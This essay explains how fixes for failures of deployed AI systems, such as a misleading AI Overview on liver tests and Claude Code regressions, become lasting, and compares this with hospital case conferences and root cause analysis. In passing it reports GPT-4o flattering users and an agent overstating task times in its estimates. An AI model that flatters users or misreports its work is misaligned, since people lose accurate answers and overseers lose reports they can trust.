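# How Failures of Deployed AI Systems Lead to Lasting Changes in Behaviour

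## What it takes for a failure to change a deployed model

A deployed AI system is one that people outside its development team use for real purposes, such as a chatbot, a summary above search results, an agent that edits code or a driverless car. These systems fail regularly. An incident is an event in which one of them causes harm, nearly causes it, or clearly behaves against its developer's intentions. A fix is any change made in response, whether to the model, its instructions, its tools or the organisation around it. Many incidents lead to no fix, and many fixes work only for a while before the same kind of failure happens again, which is called a recurrence.

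A shortage of reports is rarely the whole problem. In *Learning Loops in the Age of AI*, Bosch and Olsson (2026) distinguish feedback, the data that comes back from products in the field, from learning, the improvements a company makes with that data. They observe that most companies have ample feedback but do not automatically learn from it. They base this judgement on years of work with software firms and 17 expert interviews, not on a count of cases.

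### One wrong answer, followed through five steps

A failure changes a system permanently only if someone notices it, someone finds the cause, the developer chooses a fix and tests it, and the fix carries over to later models. One failure, involving a question about liver tests, went through all five steps in public.

The problem came to light in early 2025, according to the British Liver Trust (2026), a UK charity. People who typed "What is the normal range for liver blood tests" into Google got a misleading AI Overview, the generated summary above ordinary search results. The Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a report that UK health charities compiled that spring, says the first summary was accurate only for adult men. Its references came from the United States and India, whose standards differ from British ones, so the figures could be wrong by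 a factor of up to ten. It also left out that some people with serious liver disease have normal results, so a reader with normal results might skip a follow-up appointment.

It took a specialist charity to spot this, because patients who look up the normal range don't already know it. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. The claim about reporting is slightly overstated, since many AI products have a thumbs-down button, but only the company receives that feedback.

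Finding the cause was harder, partly because the two sides disagreed about whether there was a fault. The charities blamed foreign sources and missing context. Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026). A complaint disputed in this way can easily be logged without leading to any change.

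Developers who accept that something is wrong can still struggle to find the cause. In March 2026 users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three unrelated changes that affected different users at different times. At first the company could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems. One change introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the bug because two unrelated experiments hid it.

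The developer then has to choose a fix. The Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information* records that the charities presented their report to Google in July 2025. They wanted Google to suspend AI summaries on health topics in the UK until it had resolved the accuracy problems. About six months later, after a Guardian investigation, Google removed the summaries for two nearly identical search phrases, the one about liver blood tests and another about liver function tests. The Tom's Guide article *'We work to make broad improvements'* reports that Google would not comment on individual removals. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it also changed the underlying system.

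New York City made a similar choice with a chatbot for business owners, whose errors included telling them they could take a cut of their employees' tips. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would take. A new mayor, looking for savings, called the bot "functionally unusable", and it was no longer available by 4 February 2026.

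Journalists did most of the testing of the liver fix. Two days after the Guardian reported the removals, Gizmodo ran both searches and got ordinary excerpts from web pages, but this checked only the exact wording of those searches. The British Liver Trust welcomed the change but warned that the same question worded differently might still bring up a misleading summary.

The last step is keeping the fix in place, and in this case the model changed almost immediately. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported that Google made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews worldwide on 27 January 2026. A block on two phrases can survive such a switch because it is separate from the model, but any findings about the old model's answers to related questions needed checking again.

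The usual way to carry a lesson over to a new model is to turn the incident into an evaluation, a repeatable test of a model's behaviour. An evaluation is launch-blocking if a bad result can stop a release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of such tests, including tests for previously observed failures, whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change.

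Some developers try to automate the whole chain. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system for small language models that sorts logged outputs into passes and failures, groups the failures by type, and labels each group as fixable or not. Before retraining, it probes the live model to confirm that a weakness is systematic. Without that probe, a developer may retrain the model over a few chance failures.

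### How developers train and serve a chat model

A chat model takes in text and calculates how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. Its weights, which are billions of numbers, determine those calculations. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a person or program gives them a score, called the reward signal, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

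The developer then freezes the weights and copies them to servers. When a user sends a message, software assembles one long text. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Stored notes about the user may follow, then any documents the software has fetched, then the conversation so far. The model continues that text one fragment at a time. Separate filters may block the result, and if the model has tools, other software runs the searches or commands in the model's output.

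Answering a user does not normally change a deployed model's weights. When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction is only text in that conversation and is lost when the conversation ends, unless the product stores it or the developer later trains on it. A system's answers can also change when the documents it retrieves change. According to the Patient Information Forum, the MS Society discovered by chance that an AI Overview wrongly presented two forms of multiple sclerosis as successive stages. The charity published a web page answering that specific question, and the summary then became accurate.

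### Six places to make a change

A developer can therefore act on a failure in several places, which differ in speed and reach. The speeds below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Place | Speed | Whom it reaches | Survives a new session? | Carries over to another user? | Survives a new model version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Usually weeks or months | Everyone on that version | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer trains the lesson in again |
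| System prompt | Minutes to days | Everyone using that product | Yes | Yes | The text does; its effect may not |
| Filters around the model | Hours to days | Everyone whose messages pass through them | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Memory | Immediate | One user, or a team that shares a file | Yes | Only if shared | The text does; its effect may not |
| Tools and permissions | Minutes to days | Everyone with the same settings | Yes | If an administrator sets them centrally | Yes |
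| The product itself | Days to weeks | Everyone using it | Yes | Yes | Until a redesign |

A change to a model's weights is permanent only for that version. A new model may start from different weights, and the fix carries over only through the training data, the reward signal or a test that someone kept. Retraining also requires the most elaborate process. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, a guide for engineers, recommends that teams flag failures, check and label the data, retrain, and rerun the full set of evaluations before release. They should also be ready to roll back, which means replacing a faulty version with an earlier one. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

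System prompts are quick to edit, but an instruction that helped one model may do nothing for the next, or do harm. Anthropic retunes Claude Code before each model release because every model behaves slightly differently.

Prompts and memory also work only if the model follows them, whereas a permission holds whatever the model does. Hospital investigators rank their remedies on much the same principle. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) gives a small example from six weeks of coding agents working in one personal repository. A written rule told agents not to exaggerate how long quick tasks would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates of at least twice the real time in two of three runs, both with and without the rule. When another model put a forbidden dash in a letter, an automatic check rejected the file and the model corrected it. Three runs per condition is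 very little evidence, though the paper also cites larger benchmark studies that support the same conclusion.

### Four tests of a lasting change

A fix counts as a lasting change if it passes four tests. The failure must stay rare in new situations, over time and in later model versions, and the fix must not introduce new faults as serious as the one it corrected.

The first test of a fix is the original case, which should fail without the fix and pass with it. People tend to skip checking that it fails without the fix. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five old failures in copies of the repository, with and without their fixes. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, completed four of the tasks. In three of those four, the failure did not appear even with the fix removed, so a clean result with the fix in place would not have been evidence that the fix worked. In the fourth, the fix was an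 automatic check. The agent failed to update counts in the documentation in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two completed runs with it.

A fix also has to cover reworded and related cases. In the same repository, a guard against a destructive command recognised its usual spelling but missed it when an extra option was inserted in the middle. Checks for outdated documentation had the same weakness. Each blocked one form of the problem, and another form appeared within one to nine days.

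A later version of a model can unintentionally undo a fix. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) tracked how Anthropic's small Haiku models treat doctests, which are usage examples inside Python code that double as tests. Haiku 3 preserved all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 preserved them all again, so checking only the first and last versions would have missed the change. Behaviour may also change while the version name stays the same. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. The paper suggests that a silent infrastructure change may be the cause, but model output also varies from run to run, and one instance is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

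The fourth test looks for damage elsewhere, which average scores easily hide. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that an update can make some tests fail and others pass while the total barely moves. If a model passes 900 of 1,000 tests, and a new version fails 40 of those but passes 42 others that used to fail, the score rises from 90.0% to 90.2% despite the 40 new failures. Fine-tuning can cause this kind of damage. *ReCatcher* (2025), which studied models that are now old, found that the choice of training data could introduce syntax errors into the code a model wrote.

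A change to a system prompt can also cause a regression that initial testing misses. Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April 2026 to make the agent less wordy, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

### How many clean uses it takes

If a developer patches a fault and it does not recur in *n* independent uses, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. For a true failure rate *p*, the chance of *n* clean uses in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make such a run even less likely. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have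 not yet occurred*, a note written for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper in which the statistician Hanley warned against treating a technique as safe because nothing had yet gone wrong.

To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 uses without it. Three uses without it show almost nothing, because the upper bound on the failure rate is still 63%. That figure comes from the exact formula, since the approximation breaks down at such small numbers.

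The uses also have to be comparable. A search engine handles 30,000 queries almost instantly, but only questions about liver tests count towards the liver fault. Someone also has to be looking for failures. If users report one failure in ten, it takes 300,000 comparable uses without a complaint to support the same claim.

A week without reported failures after a patch may be weak evidence that the patch worked. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 relevant uses and a product gets 2,000 such uses a week, about 82% of weeks would pass without a failure even with no fix. If users report only one failure in ten, about 98% of weeks would pass without a complaint. Patches can also seem more effective than they are because developers tend to act after an unusual cluster of failures, and the failure rate is likely to return to a more ordinary level whatever they do.

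The rule of three also leaves out what people already know. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the estimate should use all the available information. After an incident, that always includes the fact that the system has failed this way before. Suppose the failure used to occur in one of every 1,000 uses, and engineers think it equally likely that their patch removed the fault or did nothing. After 1,000 uses without the failure, there is still about a 27% chance that the patch did nothing. It takes roughly 3,000 such uses to bring that chance below 5%.

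Few records of fixes have numbers close to these. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged 118 agent failures and counted a failure as not recurring only if it had not repeated for at least seven days after its fix. Thirty-nine recurred and eight did not. The other 71 had no known outcome, 53 of them because the study ended less than a week after the fix.

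## Morbidity and mortality conferences: when reviewing cases changes care

Hospitals have tried to learn from individual failures for much longer than AI developers have, and researchers have studied how well hospitals do it. One of the main tools hospitals use is the morbidity and mortality conference, a regular meeting where clinicians review deaths and complications. Morbidity means illness or injury, including harm from treatment.

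The Boston surgeon Ernest Codman was an early advocate of reviewing outcomes. In 1918 he published the results of his own small hospital, which had treated 337 patients with 123 adverse outcomes, and sorted the errors by causes such as poor technique, poor judgement and wrong diagnosis. Codman also believed that publicly shaming bad surgeons would make hospitals improve. Russell (2025), in *The evolution of the surgery morbidity and mortality conference*, describes the reaction when Codman unveiled a cartoon at a 1915 meeting showing Boston's doctors getting rich from gullible patients. Many in the audience stormed out, the local medical society asked him to stop chairing its surgical section, and nearly all his colleagues shunned him.

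Russell dates the first modern conference to 1935, when a committee in Philadelphia began reviewing deaths that occurred soon after surgery. Anaesthetists voluntarily presented their own cases to other doctors, not to the public. By 1983 the body that accredits US residency programmes, which train doctors as specialists, had made the conference part of its standards for every programme.

### How a conference runs

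*Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference* (Dermody, Thorne and Morrison, 2025) describes the meetings of an ear, nose and throat department at the University of Michigan. Doctors submit every complication, every death within 90 days of surgery, and every unplanned readmission or return to the operating theatre within 30 days. They also submit near misses, which could have harmed a patient but did not. Department leaders usually pick three cases for each hour-long monthly meeting. The trainee most closely involved in a case presents it in ten minutes, covering what happened, what contributed to it, what the medical literature recommends and what the department could do. A moderator then leads five minutes of discussion.

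In *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, Xiong, Johnson and colleagues (2016) reviewed 38 articles and found that surgical departments mostly met weekly and discussed many cases, while medical departments mostly met monthly and discussed fewer. Trainees were the most common presenters in both.

The audience is mainly doctors. François, Prate and colleagues (2016), in *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, studied 59 conferences at three French university hospitals. In the median conference, 80% of the department's senior doctors came to at least one meeting in the year, compared with 8% of its nurses. Nurses and staff from other departments may know things about a case that the doctors don't, but de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming (2023), in *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, warn that outsiders can make people less willing to speak openly. Choosing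 a presenter involves a similar trade-off. Someone who treated the patient knows the details but may feel ashamed, and a trainee may find it hard to criticise the senior doctors involved.

De Vos and colleagues advise departments to end the discussion with a written plan of who will do what, how and by when, and to check on earlier plans at later meetings. They advise against conclusions such as "be more careful next time" and suggest discussing what would help people to be careful.

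### Teaching doctors and improving care

Conferences aim both to teach doctors and to improve care, and the best case for one aim may be a poor choice for the other. A rare complication can teach trainees a lot of medicine even if the hospital will not see another for years, while a recurring administrative fault may teach them very little but put many more patients at risk.

The Michigan department reviewed a fault of the second kind. When surgeons ordered treatment to prevent blood clots while a patient was still in the surgical recovery phase, the order disappeared from the electronic record once the patient moved to a ward. Residents had known about this for years and had found ways around it. Their workarounds had probably protected many patients, but they also made the fault easier to tolerate. After one patient went without the treatment, the department discussed the case at its conference.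 Within two weeks, the hospital had changed the record system so that these orders carry over automatically for every patient.

*Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation* (Steel, Janda and colleagues, 2024) included 16 studies. Twelve discussed education as an aim and twelve discussed quality improvement, but several described the two as in conflict. A survey of 151 US emergency medicine programmes, for example, found that education departments still often ran the conferences, which had weak links to the hospital's improvement work. A paper on another survey, of 129 surgical departments in the United States and Canada, suggests that the emphasis on education may have left less room for record-keeping.

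Steel and colleagues also cite work in which standard procedures supported improvement without making the teaching worse. The Michigan template addresses the conflict between the two by requiring presenters to state whether they are discussing a case as a safety event or as an educational opportunity.

### When review becomes a ritual

The sociologist Charles Bosk spent 18 months with a surgical training programme in the 1970s. In *Forgive and Remember*, he describes the conference as a ritual that surgeons use to acknowledge an error in front of their peers, make sense of it and show trainees how a responsible surgeon behaves. He says the surgeon puts on a "hair shirt", the rough garment that penitents used to wear.

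The Association for Academic Surgery summarises Bosk's four categories of error. Technical errors are failures of skill, and judgemental errors are wrong decisions about treatment. Normative errors break rules that all surgeons share, such as being honest about mistakes, while quasi-normative errors go against the preferences of a particular senior surgeon. All four describe something a surgeon did wrong, so they leave out faults such as a badly designed ward.

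The surgeon Pauline Chen describes such a case in the literary magazine VQR. When Chen was a second-year resident, a sedated patient in the corner room of a temporary intensive care unit worked an arm free and pulled out his breathing tube. Nobody saw him do it, and he died. At the conference, senior surgeons questioned Chen in detail about the patient's cancer treatment and his last day. The department chief then said the real problem was the room, because staff could not properly monitor a patient there. Another surgeon said one of her own patients had been poorly monitored in the same room.

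The conference identified the cause and cleared Chen of blame. But at least one surgeon had already known about a problem with the room, and the patient was put there anyway. The hospital later replaced the temporary unit, but it was already renovating the permanent one, so the replacement may have had nothing to do with the conference.

A conference is *only* a ritual when it serves this social purpose but doesn't change care. This is more likely when departments choose cases because they are interesting, participants either blame someone or avoid mentioning the error, most of the audience only listens, or nobody takes responsibility for acting on the lesson.

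The best counts of how people discuss errors come from *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues, 2003). The researchers trained nine residents to observe conferences at four US teaching hospitals between July 2000 and April 2001. For each case, the observers judged whether care had harmed the patient (an adverse event), whether an error had caused the harm, and how people talked about it.

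| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cases observed | 100 | 232 |
| Average time per case | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Time spent on invited speakers | 43.1% | 0% |
| Time spent on audience discussion | 15.2% | 36.6% |
| Cases with an adverse event | 37 (37%) | 166 (72%) |
| Cases in which an error caused an adverse event | 18 (18%) | 98 (42%) |
| Such errors that people discussed as errors | 10 (48%) | 85 (77%) |
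| Such errors that people attributed to a particular cause | 8 of 21 (38%) | 88 of 112 (79%) |

Medical conferences spent almost three times as long on each case as surgical ones, but the percentages imply that audience discussion took only slightly longer, at roughly five minutes per case compared with four. According to UCSF's *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003), someone who regularly attended medical conferences would hear errors discussed about seven times a year, compared with 44 times in surgery. Even in surgery, conference leaders rarely said explicitly that they were discussing an error, and rarely admitted to one of their own.

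Pierluissi and colleagues suggest that accreditation rules explain much of the difference. Surgical programmes had to discuss all deaths and complications every week, while medical programmes had no similar requirement. That is plausible, but surgery and internal medicine differ in many other ways. An operation has a clear start and an identifiable surgeon, which may make errors easier to recognise. The counts are also more than 20 years old, and in 2003 Robert Wachter, who chaired UCSF's patient safety committee, already thought that the conferences had improved since they were observed.

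Departments do not always discuss every complication, even when a rule requires it. MDedge, a medical news site, reported a comparison at Massachusetts General Hospital between the weekly surgical conference and a nurse's systematic review of records. The nurse examined 1,439 operations and found 28 deaths, and complications in 29% of the operations. The conferences covered 14 of the deaths, and complications in 6% of the operations. A department that relies on its conference to learn how often something goes wrong will therefore underestimate the rate. A registry (a systematic record of outcomes) can supply the rate, and the department can use the conference to examine a few cases closely.

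De Vos and colleagues describe a more radical approach from their surgical department in Leiden, the Netherlands. At each weekly meeting, staff review all the patients who left hospital in the past week, including those whose treatment went well, and all those due for admission in the next. Nobody has to choose which cases to review, and staff see how often things go right, but there is less time for each case.

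The habit of blaming individuals is harder to remove. After one children's surgery department adopted a more structured way of analysing cases, it still attributed 79% of failures to individuals, down from nearly all of them. Avoiding any talk of error also makes it harder to find a cause. De Vos and colleagues note that team spirit can help or hinder a review, since people who support one another may hold back criticism to avoid giving offence.

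### From discussion to completed action

A conference can succeed in four ways. Attendees may rate it highly, the meeting may agree on an action, someone may complete the action, and patients may then do better. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next, and much of the research measures only the first. Thirteen of the 16 studies in the review by Steel and colleagues used surveys of organisers or participants. The review deliberately excluded studies that measured clinical outcomes instead of the conference process, so it cannot show whether conferences help patients. Steel and colleagues also concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine how best to run a conference.

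The test of the Michigan template also relied on a survey. Attendees filled in 127 questionnaires over the three monthly conferences before the department introduced its standard slides, and 61 over the three after. Dermody and colleagues compared the scores using Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The largest improvement, 0.63, was in how clearly presenters explained why they had chosen a case. The smallest, 0.27, was in identifying corrective actions, where the authors did not report a statistically significant rise.

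The template therefore helped least with the part of the meeting that leads most directly to change. Scores for "improvement in patient outcomes" rose significantly, but they reflected attendees' opinions of whether patients would benefit, and nobody measured whether patients did. The number of responses also halved, so the people who answered after the template was introduced may have differed from those who answered before.

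François and colleagues read a year of documents from each of the 59 conferences, observed one meeting of each, and found 282 planned improvements from 42 of the departments. A year later they asked the people in charge what had happened to these improvements and checked the answers against documents.

- 150 of the improvements (53%) had a named person in charge.
- 97 (34%) had a deadline.
- 187 (66%) were complete, and another 28 (10%) were partly complete.
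- 73 (26%) had received some evaluation of their effect, but only 35 (12%) a formal one, using an audit or a measured indicator.

Two-thirds of the planned improvements were completed, which is better than the description of conferences as rituals would suggest. Evaluation was weaker, and for almost three-quarters of the improvements nobody had checked whether they made any difference. Only eight of the 59 conferences routinely followed up earlier actions at later meetings, and only three used a structured method to analyse causes. One such method, root cause analysis, can take many hours outside the meeting, and François and colleagues cite an estimate of 35 hours per case.

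They also looked for features of successful conferences. Each improvement earned up to six points for having a person in charge and a deadline, and for being completed and evaluated. A conference's score was the total for all its improvements. Conferences in the higher-scoring half were more likely than those in the lower half to use standard presentations with slides (81% against 29%) and to keep written records of decisions (94% against 57%). Only these two features remained associated with a high score after statistical adjustment.

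The result for written records is less informative than it looks because the researchers found many of the improvements by reading documents. A conference that kept no record of its decisions would score low even if its staff had acted on them. A conference also scores higher for agreeing on more actions, whether or not they are useful. Having a named owner earns points by definition, so the score cannot show whether ownership makes completion more likely.

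Myren, de Hullu and colleagues (2022), in *Cyclic workflow to improve implementation of learning points*, tried to make follow-up routine in a Dutch gynaecological cancer department that discusses one adverse event a month with the patient present. Each task went on a list with a named person, a desired result, the steps needed and a target date. A researcher contacted that person after two weeks, after a month and, if necessary, after three months. The last 15 minutes of every meeting were set aside for tasks from earlier meetings.

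Over ten meetings the department agreed on 39 tasks and completed 37. In one case a wound had reopened after a surgeon closed it with two short sutures tied together, which left a weak spot. The department ordered 300 cm sutures, so surgeons no longer needed to join two. The two unfinished tasks belonged to people in other departments, who were harder to motivate.

The 95% completion rate is high, but there was no comparison group, and the researcher who sent the reminders also ran the study. The department might complete fewer tasks once that person leaves. The completed tasks also varied widely, and only some included follow-up that could reveal that the action had not worked. After a case of heavy bleeding, the department stocked two products to stop bleeding and gave staff a lecture about them. The list of completed tasks notes that one of the products is no longer available. After a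 wound infection, by contrast, staff recorded for six months whether they had rinsed wounds with an antiseptic, and then evaluated its use.

De Vos and colleagues suggest that a dedicated committee could take over the follow-up so it doesn't depend on one enthusiast. Controlled studies have linked such a committee, along with clearer aims and a more standard meeting format, to more completed improvements, but have not found consistent effects on what trainees learn.

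### Do conferences lower mortality?

In *Informing best practice for conducting morbidity and mortality reviews*, Joseph, Garrubba and Melder (2017) conclude that these reviews "decrease gross mortality rates". They searched one academic database and Google, and included 31 documents, 11 of them from outside peer-reviewed journals. They acknowledge that very little peer-reviewed research looks at patient outcomes, which fits poorly with such a firm conclusion.

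The claim that reviewing cases changes care rests largely on a programme that Antonacci and colleagues ran at three hospitals and an outpatient centre. Xiong and colleagues report that gross mortality there fell by 40% over four years. But the programme involved much more than a meeting. *Morbidity and mortality conferences in general surgery* (Slater, Sekhon and colleagues, 2020) explains that reviewers graded possible quality problems and sent report cards to individual surgeons and their department heads. The hospitals restricted or removed the operating privileges of 3% of surgeons. Slater and colleagues also point out that there was no comparison with the period before the programme began.

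The conferences may have reduced deaths under those conditions by improving care, but the report cards or the restrictions on some surgeons may also have reduced them. Deaths may also have fallen because the hospitals treated healthier patients in later years, which an adjustment for age only partly addresses, or because surgery and anaesthesia improved in general. The evidence on report cards is no stronger. A review for AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, found 13 new studies of whether surgical report cards improve outcomes. None was a randomised trial, and all but one had a moderate or high risk of bias.

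Joseph and colleagues cite a second work for the fall in gross mortality, but their reference numbers seem not to match their reference list, so it could be either a 2008 chapter on redesigning the conference or a 2014 paper on learning from deaths. They also cite a German study that combined quality measurement with peer review in hospitals that had been performing poorly. Some improvement was likely whatever these hospitals did, just as failures are likely to fall after an unusual cluster with or without a patch. Joseph and colleagues warn that this finding comes from observational, non-randomised data, but they do not repeat the warning in their conclusions.

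Xiong and colleagues also cite a study by Kirschenbaum and colleagues of an intensive care programme that combined patient audits with a focused conference. Cardiac arrests fell from 3.1 to 0.6 per 1,000, and deaths from 34 to 24 per 1,000. Xiong and colleagues introduce this as one of several "controlled studies", but list it in their table as a before-and-after survey. If the two rates have the same denominator, there were 2.5 fewer arrests and 10 fewer deaths per 1,000, so preventing arrests could account for at most a quarter of the fall in deaths. The rest must have come from other improvements, a change in the patients, or chance.

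None of these designs can show whether conferences reduce deaths. François and colleagues note that some studies found no improvement in patient outcomes, probably because the outcomes were too rare. If mortality started at 34 deaths per 1,000 patients, a study would need about 42,000 patients before the change and another 42,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-tenth fall, at the usual 5% significance level. A single department is unlikely to treat that many in any reasonable period. Even with enough patients, a before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of the conference from that of other changes made around the same time. Researchers would also need similar departments without the new conference, preferably choosing at random which departments started first.

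A department can more easily measure the particular failure it tried to fix. Michigan could count the patients who arrived on a ward without their clot-prevention orders, before and after the change to the record system. This would require far fewer patients and would show whether the fault had come back, though not whether the conference saved lives. Dermody and colleagues do not report such a count.

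## Incident reports and root cause analysis in hospitals: weak and strong remedies

Conferences cover the cases that doctors bring to them. Most hospitals also have an incident reporting system that any staff member can use, and they investigate the most serious incidents individually. These investigations end in written recommendations, so researchers can count the remedies hospitals propose after a failure. Researchers can much less often see whether the failure happened again.

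### Why reports pile up

A nurse who gives a patient the wrong dose, or catches the mistake in time, fills in a short form about what happened and how badly anyone was hurt. In many hospitals the form goes to the nurse's manager, who may decide how much to report higher up. A few of the most serious reports lead to a full investigation. Most of the others get a brief local review, if that, and stay in a database.

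Hospitals borrowed incident reporting from aviation but copied only part of it. Airlines had been investigating accidents systematically for decades before they set up reporting systems, and they usually gave the reports to an independent safety team, which treated them as prompts to investigate. Hospitals built the forms, categories and databases but had far less capacity to investigate the reports. They also asked for reports of almost everything, and the NHS, Britain's public health service, included any unintended event that harmed a patient or could have done. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to its national system, and probably few of those reports taught anyone anything new about falls.

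Kaveh Shojania, a patient safety researcher, told AHRQ PSNet that doctors almost never fill in incident reports, and that most come from nurses and some from pharmacists. The reports are therefore likely to omit errors that only another doctor would recognise, such as a poor choice of operation.

This makes the number of reports a bad measure of safety. Reports of an error may fall because the error has become rarer or because staff have got used to it and stopped reporting it, and they may rise because more people are looking for it. After millions of reports, there is still little evidence that reporting by itself makes care safer. As with conferences, a hospital needs a separate, systematic count of errors to know how often they happen.

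### How a root cause analysis works

A root cause analysis is a structured investigation of an incident that ends in recommendations. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required one after the most serious events since 1997. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, describe how a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State carried them out:

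1. The hospital reported the event to the state, whose rules determined whether it needed an analysis.
2. A member of the quality department put together a team of six to eight people, including senior doctors and nurses from each discipline involved.
3. The team met once or twice, usually interviewed the people involved, and settled the rest by email and phone.
4. It decided whether care had met the expected standard. If care had fallen short, the team attributed this either to systems or to an individual. It could then propose solutions.
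5. The report went to the hospital's safety committee, a committee of its board, and the state.

All this took place within 30 to 60 days of the event. The process as described ends with the report and includes no step to check whether anyone carried out the solutions or whether they worked.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a real case in which an error recurred after an investigation. A surgeon at a large hospital put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during routine cataract surgery. Staff noticed soon afterwards, and the surgeon safely replaced it. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room, one brought by an assistant and one by the surgeon, and that the double check had failed. Their action plan included a new protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme,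 better documentation, and a poster about double-checking. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital put the wrong lens into another patient's eye, this time having picked the lens personally.

The investigators had correctly identified a hazard, the second lens in the room, but all the listed actions relied on people being more careful around it, and none removed it. The hospital could instead have allowed only one lens into the room, after someone had matched it to the patient's records, though this would have moved the risk to the matching step.

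Peerally and colleagues think such outcomes are common, for reasons that have little to do with the individuals on the team. The term "root cause" encourages people to look for one cause, or a short chain of them, when several conditions usually combine. Teams do often list more than one. Kwok, Mah and Pang counted an average of 2.4 root causes per report in 214 reports from Hong Kong's public hospitals. Investigators are usually local staff without specialist training. They have 60 days to finish in the UK and 45 in the United States, and completing the report can become the goal in itself. They also have to keep working with the people they investigate, so they may stop at a cause that everyone can accept. If the real problem is a confusing device, the team may just tell staff to use it more carefully, because the hospital doesn't control the manufacturer.

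Another weakness is that each team looks at only one incident. A hospital can work hard to prevent an exact repeat of something very rare and miss a pattern across 20 smaller incidents. Peerally and colleagues would keep root cause analysis but give it to professional investigators, combine findings across incidents, and look for hazards before anyone gets hurt. Their article is an argument with examples and does not test whether these changes would reduce harm.

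### The action hierarchy

Safety specialists rank remedies by how little they depend on people remembering to act correctly. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' version of this ranking, called the action hierarchy, has three levels. The examples below are for a drug that must go only into a vein.

| Strength | Typical remedies | Example | What has to go right each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Retraining, reminders, new policies, warnings, double checks | A warning on the syringe | Someone reads the warning and acts on it |
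| Medium | Checklists, software alerts, separating products that look alike | Storing the drug away from drugs for spinal injection | Staff keep to the arrangement, even when busy |
| Strong | Removing the hazard, or physically blocking the error | Supplying the drug only in a bag too large to inject into the spine | Very little at the bedside |

Retraining is considered a weak remedy because people will always have lapses of attention, however well trained they are. Many errors happen during routine work that people can do almost without thinking. A nurse who forgets a step already knows it, so teaching it again doesn't address the cause.

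The ranking comes from engineering and expert judgement. Kellogg and colleagues point out that no trial has tested how well root cause analysis or the remedies it proposes prevent similar events, so a "strong" remedy is one that experts expect to work and to last. Grading a particular remedy also involves judgement. In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) graded recommendations from an English mental health trust. Their top category included a policy change and lockers to stop staff from carrying personal phones, although staff could presumably still carry them.

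### How often hospitals choose strong remedies

Root cause analyses in hospitals rarely recommend strong remedies. In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018) studied every root cause analysis of the most serious events in the public hospitals and health services of Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. An expert graded all 1,137 recommendations in the 227 reports using the Veterans Affairs criteria. Only 8% were strong, while 44% were medium and 48% weak, and 165 of the reports (72%) contained no strong recommendation. The most common recommendations were to review or improve a policy or document, and to train staff.

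Kellogg and colleagues found a similar record at the New York hospital, where only 106 of the 302 root cause analyses from 2001 to 2008 proposed any solution. Those 106 contained 499 solutions. (The paper's abstract gives 731, but its percentages match the lower figure.) Training made up 20% of the solutions, and reminding staff of an existing policy made up 15%. Together with new or revised policies and counselling, they made up just over half. Changes to the physical environment or to computer systems made up about 9%. After one surgical team left a sponge inside a patient, the investigators concluded that the counting policy was "effective as written" and proposed re-emphasising it at staff meetings.

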